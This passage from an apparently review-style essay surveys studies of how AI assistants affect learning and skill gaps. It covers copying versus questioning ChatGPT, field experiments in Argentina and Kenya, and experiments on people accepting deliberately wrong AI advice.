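In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) distinguish between using an assistant as a substitute for one's own work, like asking for the solution to an exercise, and using it as a complement, like asking what a command does. They ran two laboratory experiments in which German university students, mostly new to Python, spent 45 minutes working through explanations and exercises. A randomly selected half could use ChatGPT. All the students took a 20-question test before and after the session, without ChatGPT.

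Access to ChatGPT had no significant effect on learning in either experiment. In the first, the laboratory's software accidentally blocked copying and pasting, so anyone who wanted ChatGPT to solve an exercise had to type it out. The researchers enabled copying and pasting for the second experiment, three weeks later, and students with ChatGPT sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5. After adjusting for differences between the students, this included about three more requests for solutions per person and no increase in requests for explanations. In the second experiment, students sent 42% of their requests for solutions before attempting the exercise.

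The change had two opposing effects on learning. Students who could copy and paste completed 1.7 more exercises. Each additional exercise was associated with about 0.67 more correct answers on the final test, so the extra exercises corresponded to a gain of roughly 1.2 answers. But these students got 1.4 fewer answers right than students who couldn't copy and paste and had completed the same number of exercises. The net effect was a loss of about a quarter of a question, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that substitution leads students to cover more topics but understand each one less.

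The loss of 1.4 answers may be an overestimate. A student who reached the sixteenth exercise by copying is probably weaker than one who reached it unaided, even if both did equally well on the initial test. Comparing students who got equally far therefore mixes the effect of copying with differences in ability.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether access to ChatGPT widened the gap between stronger and weaker students. They combined both experiments and divided the 176 students at the median score on their first test. Access widened the gap by raising the stronger half's final scores while leaving the weaker half's almost unchanged (+0.04 questions). The effect on the stronger half was 2.53 questions larger, a significant interaction (p = 0.028). Weaker students with ChatGPT did worse than others who had completed the same number of exercises, but they also completed more exercises,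 and these effects cancelled out.

This result is clearer than any of Yi and colleagues' four estimates, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and may be too large. In both experiments, the students who received ChatGPT happened to score somewhat higher on the first test, and their scores were more spread out. The analysis recorded only whether each student was above or below the median. If the strongest students in the ChatGPT group started ahead of the strongest in the control group, some of their apparent gain was there from the start.

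Contractor and Reyes made a similar distinction among the students who chose to use AI in their experiment. They classed 49% as working with the AI, mostly by having it explain things, and 32% as having it do the work. Students who had AI do the work wrote essays 0.54 SD better than the control group's while they had it, but a week later, without it, their advantage had fallen to 0.02 SD. Students who worked with the AI had an advantage of 0.05 SD at first and 0.22 SD a week later. The difference between the two groups a week later is too imprecise to rely on, but it is in the direction expected from Lehmann and colleagues' account.

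### Whether better students simply behave differently

The difference between active and passive users may come largely from which students choose each behaviour. *Would a Short Explanation Immediately Help?*, a study of how students seek help in mathematics, points out that students who ask for help differ from others in knowledge, engagement and persistence, which can badly distort comparisons.

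In Shen and Tamkin's data, developers who spent more time writing code scored lower on the quiz, within both the AI group and the control group. The researchers attribute this to experienced programmers needing less time and already knowing more, so the correlation need not mean that writing code harms learning. The control group as a whole spent more time coding than the AI group and scored higher.

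Researchers can check for this kind of bias by comparing the control group with people who had an assistant but never used it. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, these non-users outscored the control group. In Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, the six students who ignored ChatGPT improved by 7.8 questions between the tests, compared with 4.8 for the control group. In Yi and colleagues' study, non-users did no better than the control group, so the bias may vary between studies. Where it appears, it is large enough to explain much of the difference between active and passive users.

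When Yi and colleagues estimated how much better active users scored, they adjusted for either university rank or prior knowledge, but not for motivation. They describe the links between behaviour and exam scores only as associations.

Better evidence comes from events that changed people's behaviour regardless of who they were. One was the laboratory's block on copying and pasting. Students did not choose between the two experiments based on the block, and the control groups performed similarly in both. Another was ChatGPT's service outages, which stopped students from copying from it at times unrelated to their ability. Lehmann and colleagues used these outages to study 113 students who did graded exercises at home for two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They estimated how much students relied on ChatGPT by comparing their code with solutions it had generated.

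Outages reduced the similarity between students' code and ChatGPT's, as expected. Using only the changes in similarity caused by outages, the researchers estimated that submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grade on every later question by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, because the estimate implies that ten such answers would lower a student's grade on each later question by 0.6, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. The method also assumes that outages affected later grades only by preventing students from using ChatGPT, after adjusting for how long they worked.

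These results make it more likely that copying itself reduces learning. They offer much less support for the idea that questioning an assistant improves learning, because enabling copy and paste changed how many solutions students requested but left requests for explanations about the same. Lehmann and colleagues found that students who asked for more explanations understood more of the topics they had covered, but those students chose to ask, so asking may not be what helped them, and their overall test scores were no higher.

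### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could resolve much of this by randomly assigning people to use an assistant actively or passively. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), existing trials randomised interfaces and types of feedback, and observed how people thought only partly, if at all. Trials of tutors that withhold answers come close, but those tutors also change what information students receive.

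A better design would give active and passive users the same information. After a pretest, researchers would randomly assign students at each level of prior skill to groups. Students in the active group would write down an answer and a reason before seeing the assistant's reply, then ask about anything they disagreed with. Each student in the passive group would receive the questions and replies of an active student with a similar pretest score, and could copy from them freely. The paired students would read the same text for the same length of time, but only the active student would have tried the problem and thought of the questions. A third group would work without AI, and a fourth would use the assistant however they liked. Several weeks later, everyone would take a test without AI. The test would include some worked solutions with planted errors.

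If active use causes better learning, the active group should outperform the copying group by about as much as people who choose active use outperform those who choose passive use. If the difference mostly disappears, the earlier results were largely due to differences between the people who chose each behaviour. The fourth group would allow this comparison within the same experiment, because its members choose their own approach.

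The effect on the gap would depend on who benefited from being in the active group. Weaker students might gain as much as stronger ones, which would mean their habits had been holding them back. But they might gain little because they don't know enough to question an answer usefully. Requiring everyone to work actively could then widen the gap.

Such an experiment would need nearly 800 students in the active and copying groups alone to detect a widening of 0.4 SD, the same number needed in the invented class. Yi and colleagues studied 81 Python students and 237 game theory students.

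It would also be hard to make people follow the rules. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the next pilot reduced this only to about 25%. Researchers would therefore have to compare everyone by assigned group, including those who ignored the instructions. Excluding them would leave mostly conscientious students in the active group and bring back the bias the experiment was meant to remove.

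## How prior skill changes who gains

The main evidence on gaps comes from studies that gave more and less skilled people the same assistant and compared their gains. At work, less skilled people have usually gained more while they had the assistant. Fewer studies have measured learning, and they disagree about who benefits.

### Narrowing a gap while the assistant is available

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 a simulated office task. Each person read an email from an imaginary boss and an attached report about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, then wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards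 for good answers.

The researchers divided people by education, which is only a rough measure of skill. People in the less educated group had finished high school, and some had completed less than half of a college or university course. Those in the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Scores in the table are in standard deviations, with zero set at the average for less educated people without AI.

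| Measure | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, AI | Gap, no AI | Gap, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cause of the problem | 49.5% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Overall score on the task | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up questions, answered by everyone without AI | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

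With AI, the gap in finding the cause fell by 11.2 percentage points, more than twice the standard error. The gap in overall scores fell by about three-quarters, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The true effect of AI may be somewhat larger, because about 13% of the people who were supposed to work alone appear to have used an outside chatbot. A language model graded the answers and might have been biased towards text written by AI. However, two students graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, and gave very similar scores.

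The assistant reduced failures by about the same proportion in both groups. The share of less educated people who missed the cause fell from 50.5% to 15.9%, a drop of 69%. Among more educated people, it fell from 35.3% to 11.9%, a drop of 66%. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because less educated people had more failures for the assistant to prevent. The chat logs suggest that they were slightly worse at using it.

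Among those who used the assistant, more and less educated people both asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. More educated people gave it more detailed instructions on how to reason about the problem, and 22% of them split their request into several planned steps, compared with 14% of less educated people. Less educated people more often pasted the assistant's text as their entire answer (70% versus 60%). Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain why a small gap remained.

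Most of the gap remained after the assistant was taken away. Immediately after the task, everyone worked without AI to answer follow-up questions about the same business. Less educated people who had used the assistant did somewhat better than those who had not, but the reduction in the gap, from 0.30 to 0.20 SD, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Their gain came from a question about the cause of the problem, which the assistant had just explained to many of them, so they could do well by remembering its explanation. The researchers do not describe the gain as learning because nobody had to solve a new problem.

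About 21% of less educated people asked the assistant for more help than the typical user while spending less time than usual on the task, compared with 24% of more educated people. In both groups, these quick, heavy users did about as well on the task as heavy users who spent longer, but they scored lower on the follow-up questions, by about 0.5 SD in the less educated group and 0.8 SD in the more educated group. Time is a crude measure of thought, since slow readers also take longer. People also chose how long to spend, so spending less time may not have caused the lower scores.

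Studies within single occupations have found similar narrowing. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as an AI assistant was introduced. According to Cruces and colleagues, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents resolved about 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced agents changed little. Some of the improvement may have come from learning as well as direct help, and Contractor and Reyes cite the study as evidence consistent with learning on the job.

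Cruces and colleagues also describe an experiment with 758 management consultants, on tasks that AI could do well. Consultants who started with lower scores improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the top half. In another experiment, with 444 college-educated professionals, ChatGPT most improved the writing of those who had written less well without it.

### Advice that people have to judge for themselves

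Some experiments have found the opposite. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners an assistant based on GPT-4 that offered business advice, then measured revenues and profits.

The assistant had no detectable effect on average, but its effect differed greatly between owners. Otis and colleagues found that the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If both figures are right, a strong business that began with 1.5 times the income of a weak one would end up with about 1.9 times as much. The estimate for strong businesses is uncertain, but the difference of more than 0.20 standard deviations between the two groups is better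 supported.

The researchers found no sign that weaker owners asked worse questions or received worse advice. The difference appeared to come from which advice the owners followed. Suppose the assistant suggests that a shopkeeper cut prices, advertise, stock a new product and open earlier. All four can be sensible for shops in general, but cutting prices may ruin a shop whose customers have nowhere else to go. The owner has to recognise this, which probably takes much the same skill that made some of the businesses successful to begin with. Money could also play a part, because a business with savings can afford to act on advice that a poorer one cannot.

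This suggests why the assistant narrowed the gap in Argentina but widened it in Kenya. Cruces and colleagues designed their task so that the report contained everything needed for a good answer. The assistant could write a complete reply, so people who lacked the skill to write one could submit it and score well, even if they understood little of it. In Kenya, owners still had work to do after the assistant replied, and a less skilled owner who trusted the reply could do real damage, so the assistant made skill more important.

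The explanation fits several other results, though nobody has tested it by varying only how much judgment a task needs. In a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more from AI, and debaters have to adapt the assistant's suggestions to an opponent's arguments. Software development is harder to classify because some programming tasks have a clear test of success, while others require a developer to judge whether code that works today will cause trouble later. The results also differ. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI helped less experienced people more, and a study of more than 160,000 developers in which mainly experienced ones gained.

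Better assistants would probably let people use more answers without changing them, which should narrow gaps in the work they produce. The Argentine and Kenyan experiments used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4, which current models outperform, so their effect sizes may already be out of date. But a better model would still lack information about a shopkeeper's customers unless the shopkeeper described them. In an economic model by Seth Benzell and Kyle Myers, which Cruces and colleagues discuss, inequality can rise at some stages of AI progress and fall at others, depending partly on whether people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the rest.

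### Learning among stronger and weaker students

For learning, the question is whether weaker students gain more than stronger ones once everyone works without the assistant. Contractor and Reyes's experiment shows how hard this is to answer, even when a study finds an average benefit. They released three versions of their results in 2026, all based on the same undergraduates at Middlebury, an American college. The results for weaker students changed between versions, while the average gain hardly did.

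| Version | Average gain at once | Average gain a week later | Gains by grades or admissions-test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.25 SD | 0.20 or 0.27 SD (both figures appear) | Students with low grades gained 0.40 SD at once but only 0.03 SD a week later; those with high grades gained more a week later than at first |
| July | 0.27 SD | 0.27 SD | The lowest quarter gained only 0.05 SD by grades and 0.06 SD by SAT scores; higher quarters gained more |
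| October | 0.28 SD | 0.21 SD | None in the main text |

In March, Contractor and Reyes suggested that AI narrows gaps at first but may widen them over time, because stronger students retain more of what they learn with it. They warned that the experiment was too small to detect differences between groups of students. In July, they found that the weakest students gained the least and suggested that AI may widen gaps. They had reported in March that frequent AI users gained much more than other students, but in July they found that experience with AI made no systematic difference.

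Chance could explain most of this. A quarter of the 211 students is about 53 people, so the formula for an average effect gives a standard error of about 0.27 SD for each quarter's gain, before any statistical adjustment, and about 0.39 SD for the difference between two quarters. In the July version, the lowest quarter by SAT score gained 0.06 SD and the third quarter gained 0.40 SD, a difference of less than one standard error. With estimates this uncertain, a change in how researchers group students or adjust their scores can easily reverse the order of the quarters. The experiment provides fairly good evidence of an average gain but very little evidence about whether the gap grew.

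All three versions place the gains in the middle of the score distribution, but this doesn't show that middling students benefited most, because the scores don't measure what students knew beforehand. In the October version, students with access to AI were 8.3 percentage points more likely to get at least two of the five questions right on the immediate test, and 10.6 points more likely to get at least three right. The differences at four and five were smaller. In March and July, Contractor and Reyes described the gains as concentrated among "middle-performing students". However, a student who got three questions right might be a weak student who had learned a lot or a strong one who had learned little.

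Even an equal gain for everyone could produce this pattern. The control group averaged 2.8 questions out of five, so many students were probably close to two or three, and a small improvement would move them past one of those scores. The average gain was about 0.36 of a question, which should roughly equal the sum of the changes at all five possible scores. The changes at two and three add up to 0.19, only about half the average gain.

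Cheating may also have inflated the immediate gain. The test did not allow outside help, but students who had used AI while studying were more likely to break this rule. In the October version, Contractor and Reyes report that leaving out students who admitted cheating reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. On the test a week later, proctors caught nobody cheating and no student admitted it, so the later gain is more trustworthy. If students with low grades cheated more often, that could also explain why, in the March version, they seemed to gain a lot immediately but almost nothing a week later.

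In the July version, a language model classified 32% of AI users as relying on AI to do their work. For the October version, a research assistant read the chat logs instead and found that only 7 students had the AI do the work throughout, while 46 worked with it and 20 did both. The seven had average grades of 3.75 out of 4, compared with 3.63 for those who worked with the AI. Seven people are too few to show that stronger students hand over more work, but the figures don't support the idea that weaker students do. These students were also academically strong, averaging 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, so the lowest quarter at Middlebury might be well above average elsewhere.

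Other studies of learning offer weak evidence that AI assistants widen the gap between more and less skilled learners. Lehmann and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT widened it, and Yi and colleagues' estimates were in the same direction but less certain. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This may be because only the senior lawyers could see why the assistant's drafts were better than their own, and so could reuse the ideas.

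In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues studied after-school English classes in which teachers guided students' use of Microsoft Copilot. According to Contractor and Reyes, teacher-guided practice with chatbots raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations in this trial and one in Sierra Leone. Those averages combine weaker and stronger pupils, so they do not show which group gained more.

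### Gains that arrive at different times

Who gains may also depend on when researchers test people. *Who Benefits, and When?* (Lee, 2026) followed 23 third-grade students in one class for a semester as they used a mathematics platform that chose problems to suit each child, gave immediate feedback and included games. The children took four tests, each scored out of 100. The platform was not a chatbot, and the children could not ask it to do their homework, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI assistants.

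| Time of test | Average score | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Distance between quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of semester | 54.2 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| After one month | 57.3 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| After two months | 79.5 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| After about four months | 73.3 | 56.3 | 85.0 | 28.7 |

The gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the class's scores doubled in the first month. A month later it had almost disappeared, and by the end of the semester it was slightly larger than at the start. A researcher who gave only one later test could have concluded that the platform widened the gap, closed it or left it about the same, depending on when they gave it.

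Lee found that scores at the upper quartile had risen clearly after one month, while clear gains at the median and lower quartile appeared only after two. One child's experience suggests a reason for the delay. She had changed schools and missed earlier lessons, so the platform gave her first-grade problems until she could do them before moving her on to third-grade work. A test of third-grade mathematics after one month might have missed most of what a child like her had learned.

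Two other children barely used the platform. One disliked computers, and the other forgot her password and did not know where to click. Help that adapts to weaker students can still miss the ones who need it most if they can't get started.

The study had 23 children and no comparison group, so the pattern could have many other causes. The class had ordinary lessons too, the third test may have been easier than the second, and one or two children can shift a quartile a lot in a class this small. The quartiles describe the spread of scores on each date, so the children at the bottom may not have been the same each time. The study is better evidence for testing students repeatedly than for any particular change in the gap over time.

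In Contractor and Reyes's March results, students with low grades seemed to gain first and then lose their advantage within a week, whereas in Lee's class the lowest scores rose later. Both patterns are uncertain, but both could be real, because remembering an explanation for ten minutes is a different kind of learning from building up missing arithmetic over two months.

### How a small difference could add up

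Suppose that a term of active study raises a student's score by 5 points and a term of passive study raises it by 1. Stronger students study actively 60% of the time and weaker students 30%. These numbers are invented, like the starting scores of 70 and 50 in the earlier example. Their gains each term are:

Stronger students: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 points

Weaker students: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 points

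Both groups improve, but the gap grows by 1.2 points a term, which is the difference in how often they study actively (0.3) times the extra benefit of active study (4 points). After six terms, the stronger students would have 90.4 points and the weaker students 63.2, widening the gap from 20 points to 27.2. A teacher comparing two tests a term apart would probably not notice a 1.2-point change.

So far the gap grows by the same amount every term. It would compound if knowing more also led students to work more actively, perhaps because they could more easily spot answers that looked wrong. Suppose each extra point of score raises the share of time a student is active by 1.5 percentage points. Students with 50 points are then active 30% of the time and those with 70 points 60%, as before, but both shares rise as the students improve. The gap now grows by 6% a term.

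| Terms completed | Gap with fixed habits | Gap when habits depend on score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

The two columns differ little at first, so even a study lasting a whole school year might not reveal whether a gap was compounding.

The assistant may not cause all of this growth in the gap, because stronger students may study more actively even without it. Suppose that before the assistant was introduced, stronger students studied actively 80% of the time and weaker students 70%. They would have gained 4.2 and 3.8 points a term, and the gap would have grown by 0.4 points. The assistant would account for only 0.8 of the 1.2 points. It would also have slowed both groups' learning, which a school would miss if it looked only at the gap.

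The evidence for the example's assumptions is mixed. Yi and colleagues found more active use among students from higher-ranked universities, but the Argentine and Middlebury experiments showed little sign that people with less education or lower grades were more passive overall. The benefit of active use is also uncertain. If it were 1 point a term instead of 4, the gap in the fixed-habits example would grow by only 0.3 points.

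If weaker students began to study actively 60% of the time, the gap would stop growing but would not close. To catch up, they would have to be active more often than stronger students or gain more each time. At 30% active use, they would need to gain 9 points from a full term of active study, instead of 5, to keep pace. A gain that large is possible if they are learning basic material that stronger students already know, but less likely if they lack the knowledge to understand the assistant's explanations.

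Forgetting would also limit the gap. If everyone lost 5% of what they knew each term and habits stayed fixed, the gap would level off at 24 points, where forgetting would remove the same 1.2 points a term that the difference in habits added. If habits depended on scores, the gap would keep widening slowly, because the 6% growth would slightly outpace the forgetting.

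## Motivation, trust and the acceptance of wrong answers

People who know enough to catch an assistant's mistake can still miss it if they don't check the answer. Whether they check depends partly on how much they trust the assistant, how much they enjoy thinking and how much a mistake would harm them. Researchers study this by giving people an assistant designed to be wrong some of the time and recording how often they follow it.

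Automation bias takes a particular form with chatbots, because they produce a complete answer to almost any question, usually with reasons. Someone who asks before thinking, as Daniel did, has no answer of his own to compare with the reply. To check it, he would have to work through the problem, which is the effort he wanted to avoid. He also sees little reason to check, because AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", as the researcher Steven Shaw put it in a Wharton Executive Education article (2026).

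A ready answer also makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose an assistant that nearly always got these details wrong. In the first two of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the assistant. In a later experiment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the assistant and 75.9 with it.

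When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the answers right without AI and 9.2% right with it. Some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out, because the share of right answers would not have fallen if the assistant had only filled gaps in their knowledge.

### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on cognitive surrender, with 1,372 people in the combined analysis. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

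In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat panel. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The researchers could therefore compare how the same people did with good and bad advice.

| Study 1, people with the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
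|---|---|---|
| Consulted it | 54.4% of puzzles | 52.8% of puzzles |
| Followed its answer, once consulted | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle, whether or not they consulted it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so good advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and bad advice lowered it by about 14. Judging by the figures in the table, people with an assistant solved about 45% of the puzzles on which they left the chat closed, much like people who had no assistant, so nearly all of the change came from puzzles on which they asked for help.

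The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant caused people's mistakes. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without AI also answered incorrectly more than half the time, so many of those who followed bad advice would probably have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, and it amounts to about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted the assistant.

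People with the assistant were also more confident than people without it (77.0% against 65.3% on average), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall as they received more wrong answers. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, and the explanations evidently gave them little sign of which ones were.

The second experiment added time pressure. All 485 participants could use the assistant on every puzzle except one chosen at random, and about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On the puzzle without the assistant, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted the assistant were not noticeably more likely to follow its wrong answers under the limit (72.3% of the time) than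 without the limit (74.6%).

People who reject wrong advice do not always find the right answer. Across all three experiments, people who had consulted an assistant that gave wrong advice followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but made a different mistake 7.1% of the time. Under time pressure, they rejected it and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time and rejected it but made a different mistake 13.8% of the time, so most rejections ended in another wrong answer.

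### What pay and feedback change

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of 450 people 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, those given these incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, though they still followed most of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

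Pay and feedback also improved people's own work, raising accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle they did without the assistant. With wrong advice, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 points in the group with pay and feedback. The difference between those drops could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that wrong advice hurt motivated people's accuracy less.

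Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay without feedback. In three of their experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining. Among people with the assistant, this raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the 27% or more that people got without AI. Even with this incentive, people with the assistant declined to answer no more than 8% of the questions.

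Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without paying students for accuracy. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with, on average, 95% confidence.

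| Students who gave up their correct answer | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students were no better at resisting an assistant that had misled them four times than one that had helped them four times. With feedback, they quickly learned to distrust the bad assistant and trust the good one, so two-thirds accepted a wrong answer from the good one. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to win arguments, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But everyday users also get less feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, and may learn much later, or never, whether its answer was right.

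### Trust, enjoyment of thinking and intelligence

Shaw and Nave measured three traits that might explain who accepts wrong answers. Participants filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

| People with higher scores on | Use of the assistant, Study 1 | Following it once consulted, Study 1 | Use of the assistant, Study 2 | Following it once consulted, Study 2 |
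|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | More | More | More | More |
| Need for cognition | Less | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Fluid intelligence | No clear difference | Less | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Trust was the only factor that predicted behaviour every time. In Study 1, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. Someone who would otherwise follow it 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would follow it about 93% of the time with one standard deviation more trust.

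In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition solved more of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, but once they consulted it, they followed it about as often as other people did. Enjoying thinking may therefore protect people mainly by leading them to try puzzles without consulting the assistant. People who enjoy thinking may also be better at such puzzles.

Study 2 is weak evidence that fluid intelligence doesn't protect people from accepting wrong answers, because the analysis appears to have counted right and wrong advice together. More intelligent people might follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, and the two differences would cancel out.

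In the combined data from all three studies, need for cognition (how much a person likes to think) and fluid intelligence each gave some protection against the assistant's wrong answers. For a typical person, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. This ratio fell to about 13 for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and to about 11 for someone equally far above average in fluid intelligence. It rose to about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average in trust. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting the assistant's arguments. People who like to think are therefore somewhat less likely to be misled, but their answers still depend heavily on whether the assistant is right.

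That dependence can also narrow the gap in assisted performance, because people who readily follow the assistant gain the most when it is right, although they also lose the most from its mistakes.

### Confidence with technology

A student can be highly motivated without having a high need for cognition. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it for coursework and how they approached their studies. Students who trusted AI more used it more. Heavier users reported less reflection on their own understanding, less need to understand why things work and less critical thinking.

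Students who enjoyed new technology, felt confident with computers or were comfortable taking risks also used AI more, and this heavier use was linked to lower reported engagement with their work. The links were about the same for students in earlier and later years of their degrees, and for those with more and less experience of AI. However, each comparison split fewer than 300 students into two groups, so a modest protective effect of experience could have gone undetected.

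These results make it harder to call motivated students a safe group. A student who loves computers may be curious about what an assistant can do but have little interest in checking its work. Confidence with computers could also lead a student who knows little chemistry to feel in control of an answer they cannot judge. Ambition may not help either. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that handing work over is a reasonable response to courses that reward quick results and penalise shallow effort only later, if at all. In such a course, a student who badly wants good grades has a reason to accept more answers.

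Like the PISA results, the survey cannot show that AI caused the harm, since students who already disliked reflection may have used AI more. The students also described their own habits, and nobody tested whether they caught mistakes. The published figures are partly inconsistent. The estimated effect of trust on reflection through AI use is −0.39, which falls outside its own confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45. The general pattern is more believable than the size of any particular effect.

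A better-known survey, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), has similar limits. It used questionnaires and interviews with 666 people to study AI use and critical thinking. According to *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2025), frequent users showed weaker critical thinking, especially younger ones, and Gerlich's analysis attributed much of this to cognitive offloading. But here too, the weaker thinking may have come before the frequent AI use, and adding offloading to the statistical model does not settle the order. Younger people may also differ from older ones in schooling and experience, as well as in AI use.

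### When accepting an answer is sensible

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own figures support this. Suppose the assistant is right with probability p and people behave as they did in Study 1. Access to it leaves average accuracy unchanged when:

p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5 = 45.8

p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

Access to the assistant therefore raised average accuracy if the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment it was right about half the time, and people solved about 51% of the puzzles with access, versus 45.8% without it. If it had been right 95% of the time, people with access would have solved about 69%. They did about as well as the control group when they left the chat closed, so the 36% threshold hardly depends on how often they opened it.

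The same calculation for Study 3 gives a different answer for people who were trying harder.

| Group | Solved without AI | Solved, assistant right | Solved, assistant wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last figure is uncertain by 10 points or more, again because it relies on one puzzle per person. The figures increase because people who do better alone have more right answers to lose, so the assistant has to be more reliable to be worth using. Accepting an answer will therefore be sensible more often for a beginner than for an expert. A teacher who tells every student to distrust the assistant could lower the weaker students' marks, at least on work they do with it.

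The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however reliable the assistant was, but they probably would not if they could see its record. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who received feedback followed a reliable assistant far more readily than an unreliable one. With a better assistant, people would probably follow a larger share of its right answers, which would increase the benefit, but also a larger share of its wrong ones.

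People can also do worse by accepting too little AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Teams that were good at answering questions were not consistently better at using AI. For example, one strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

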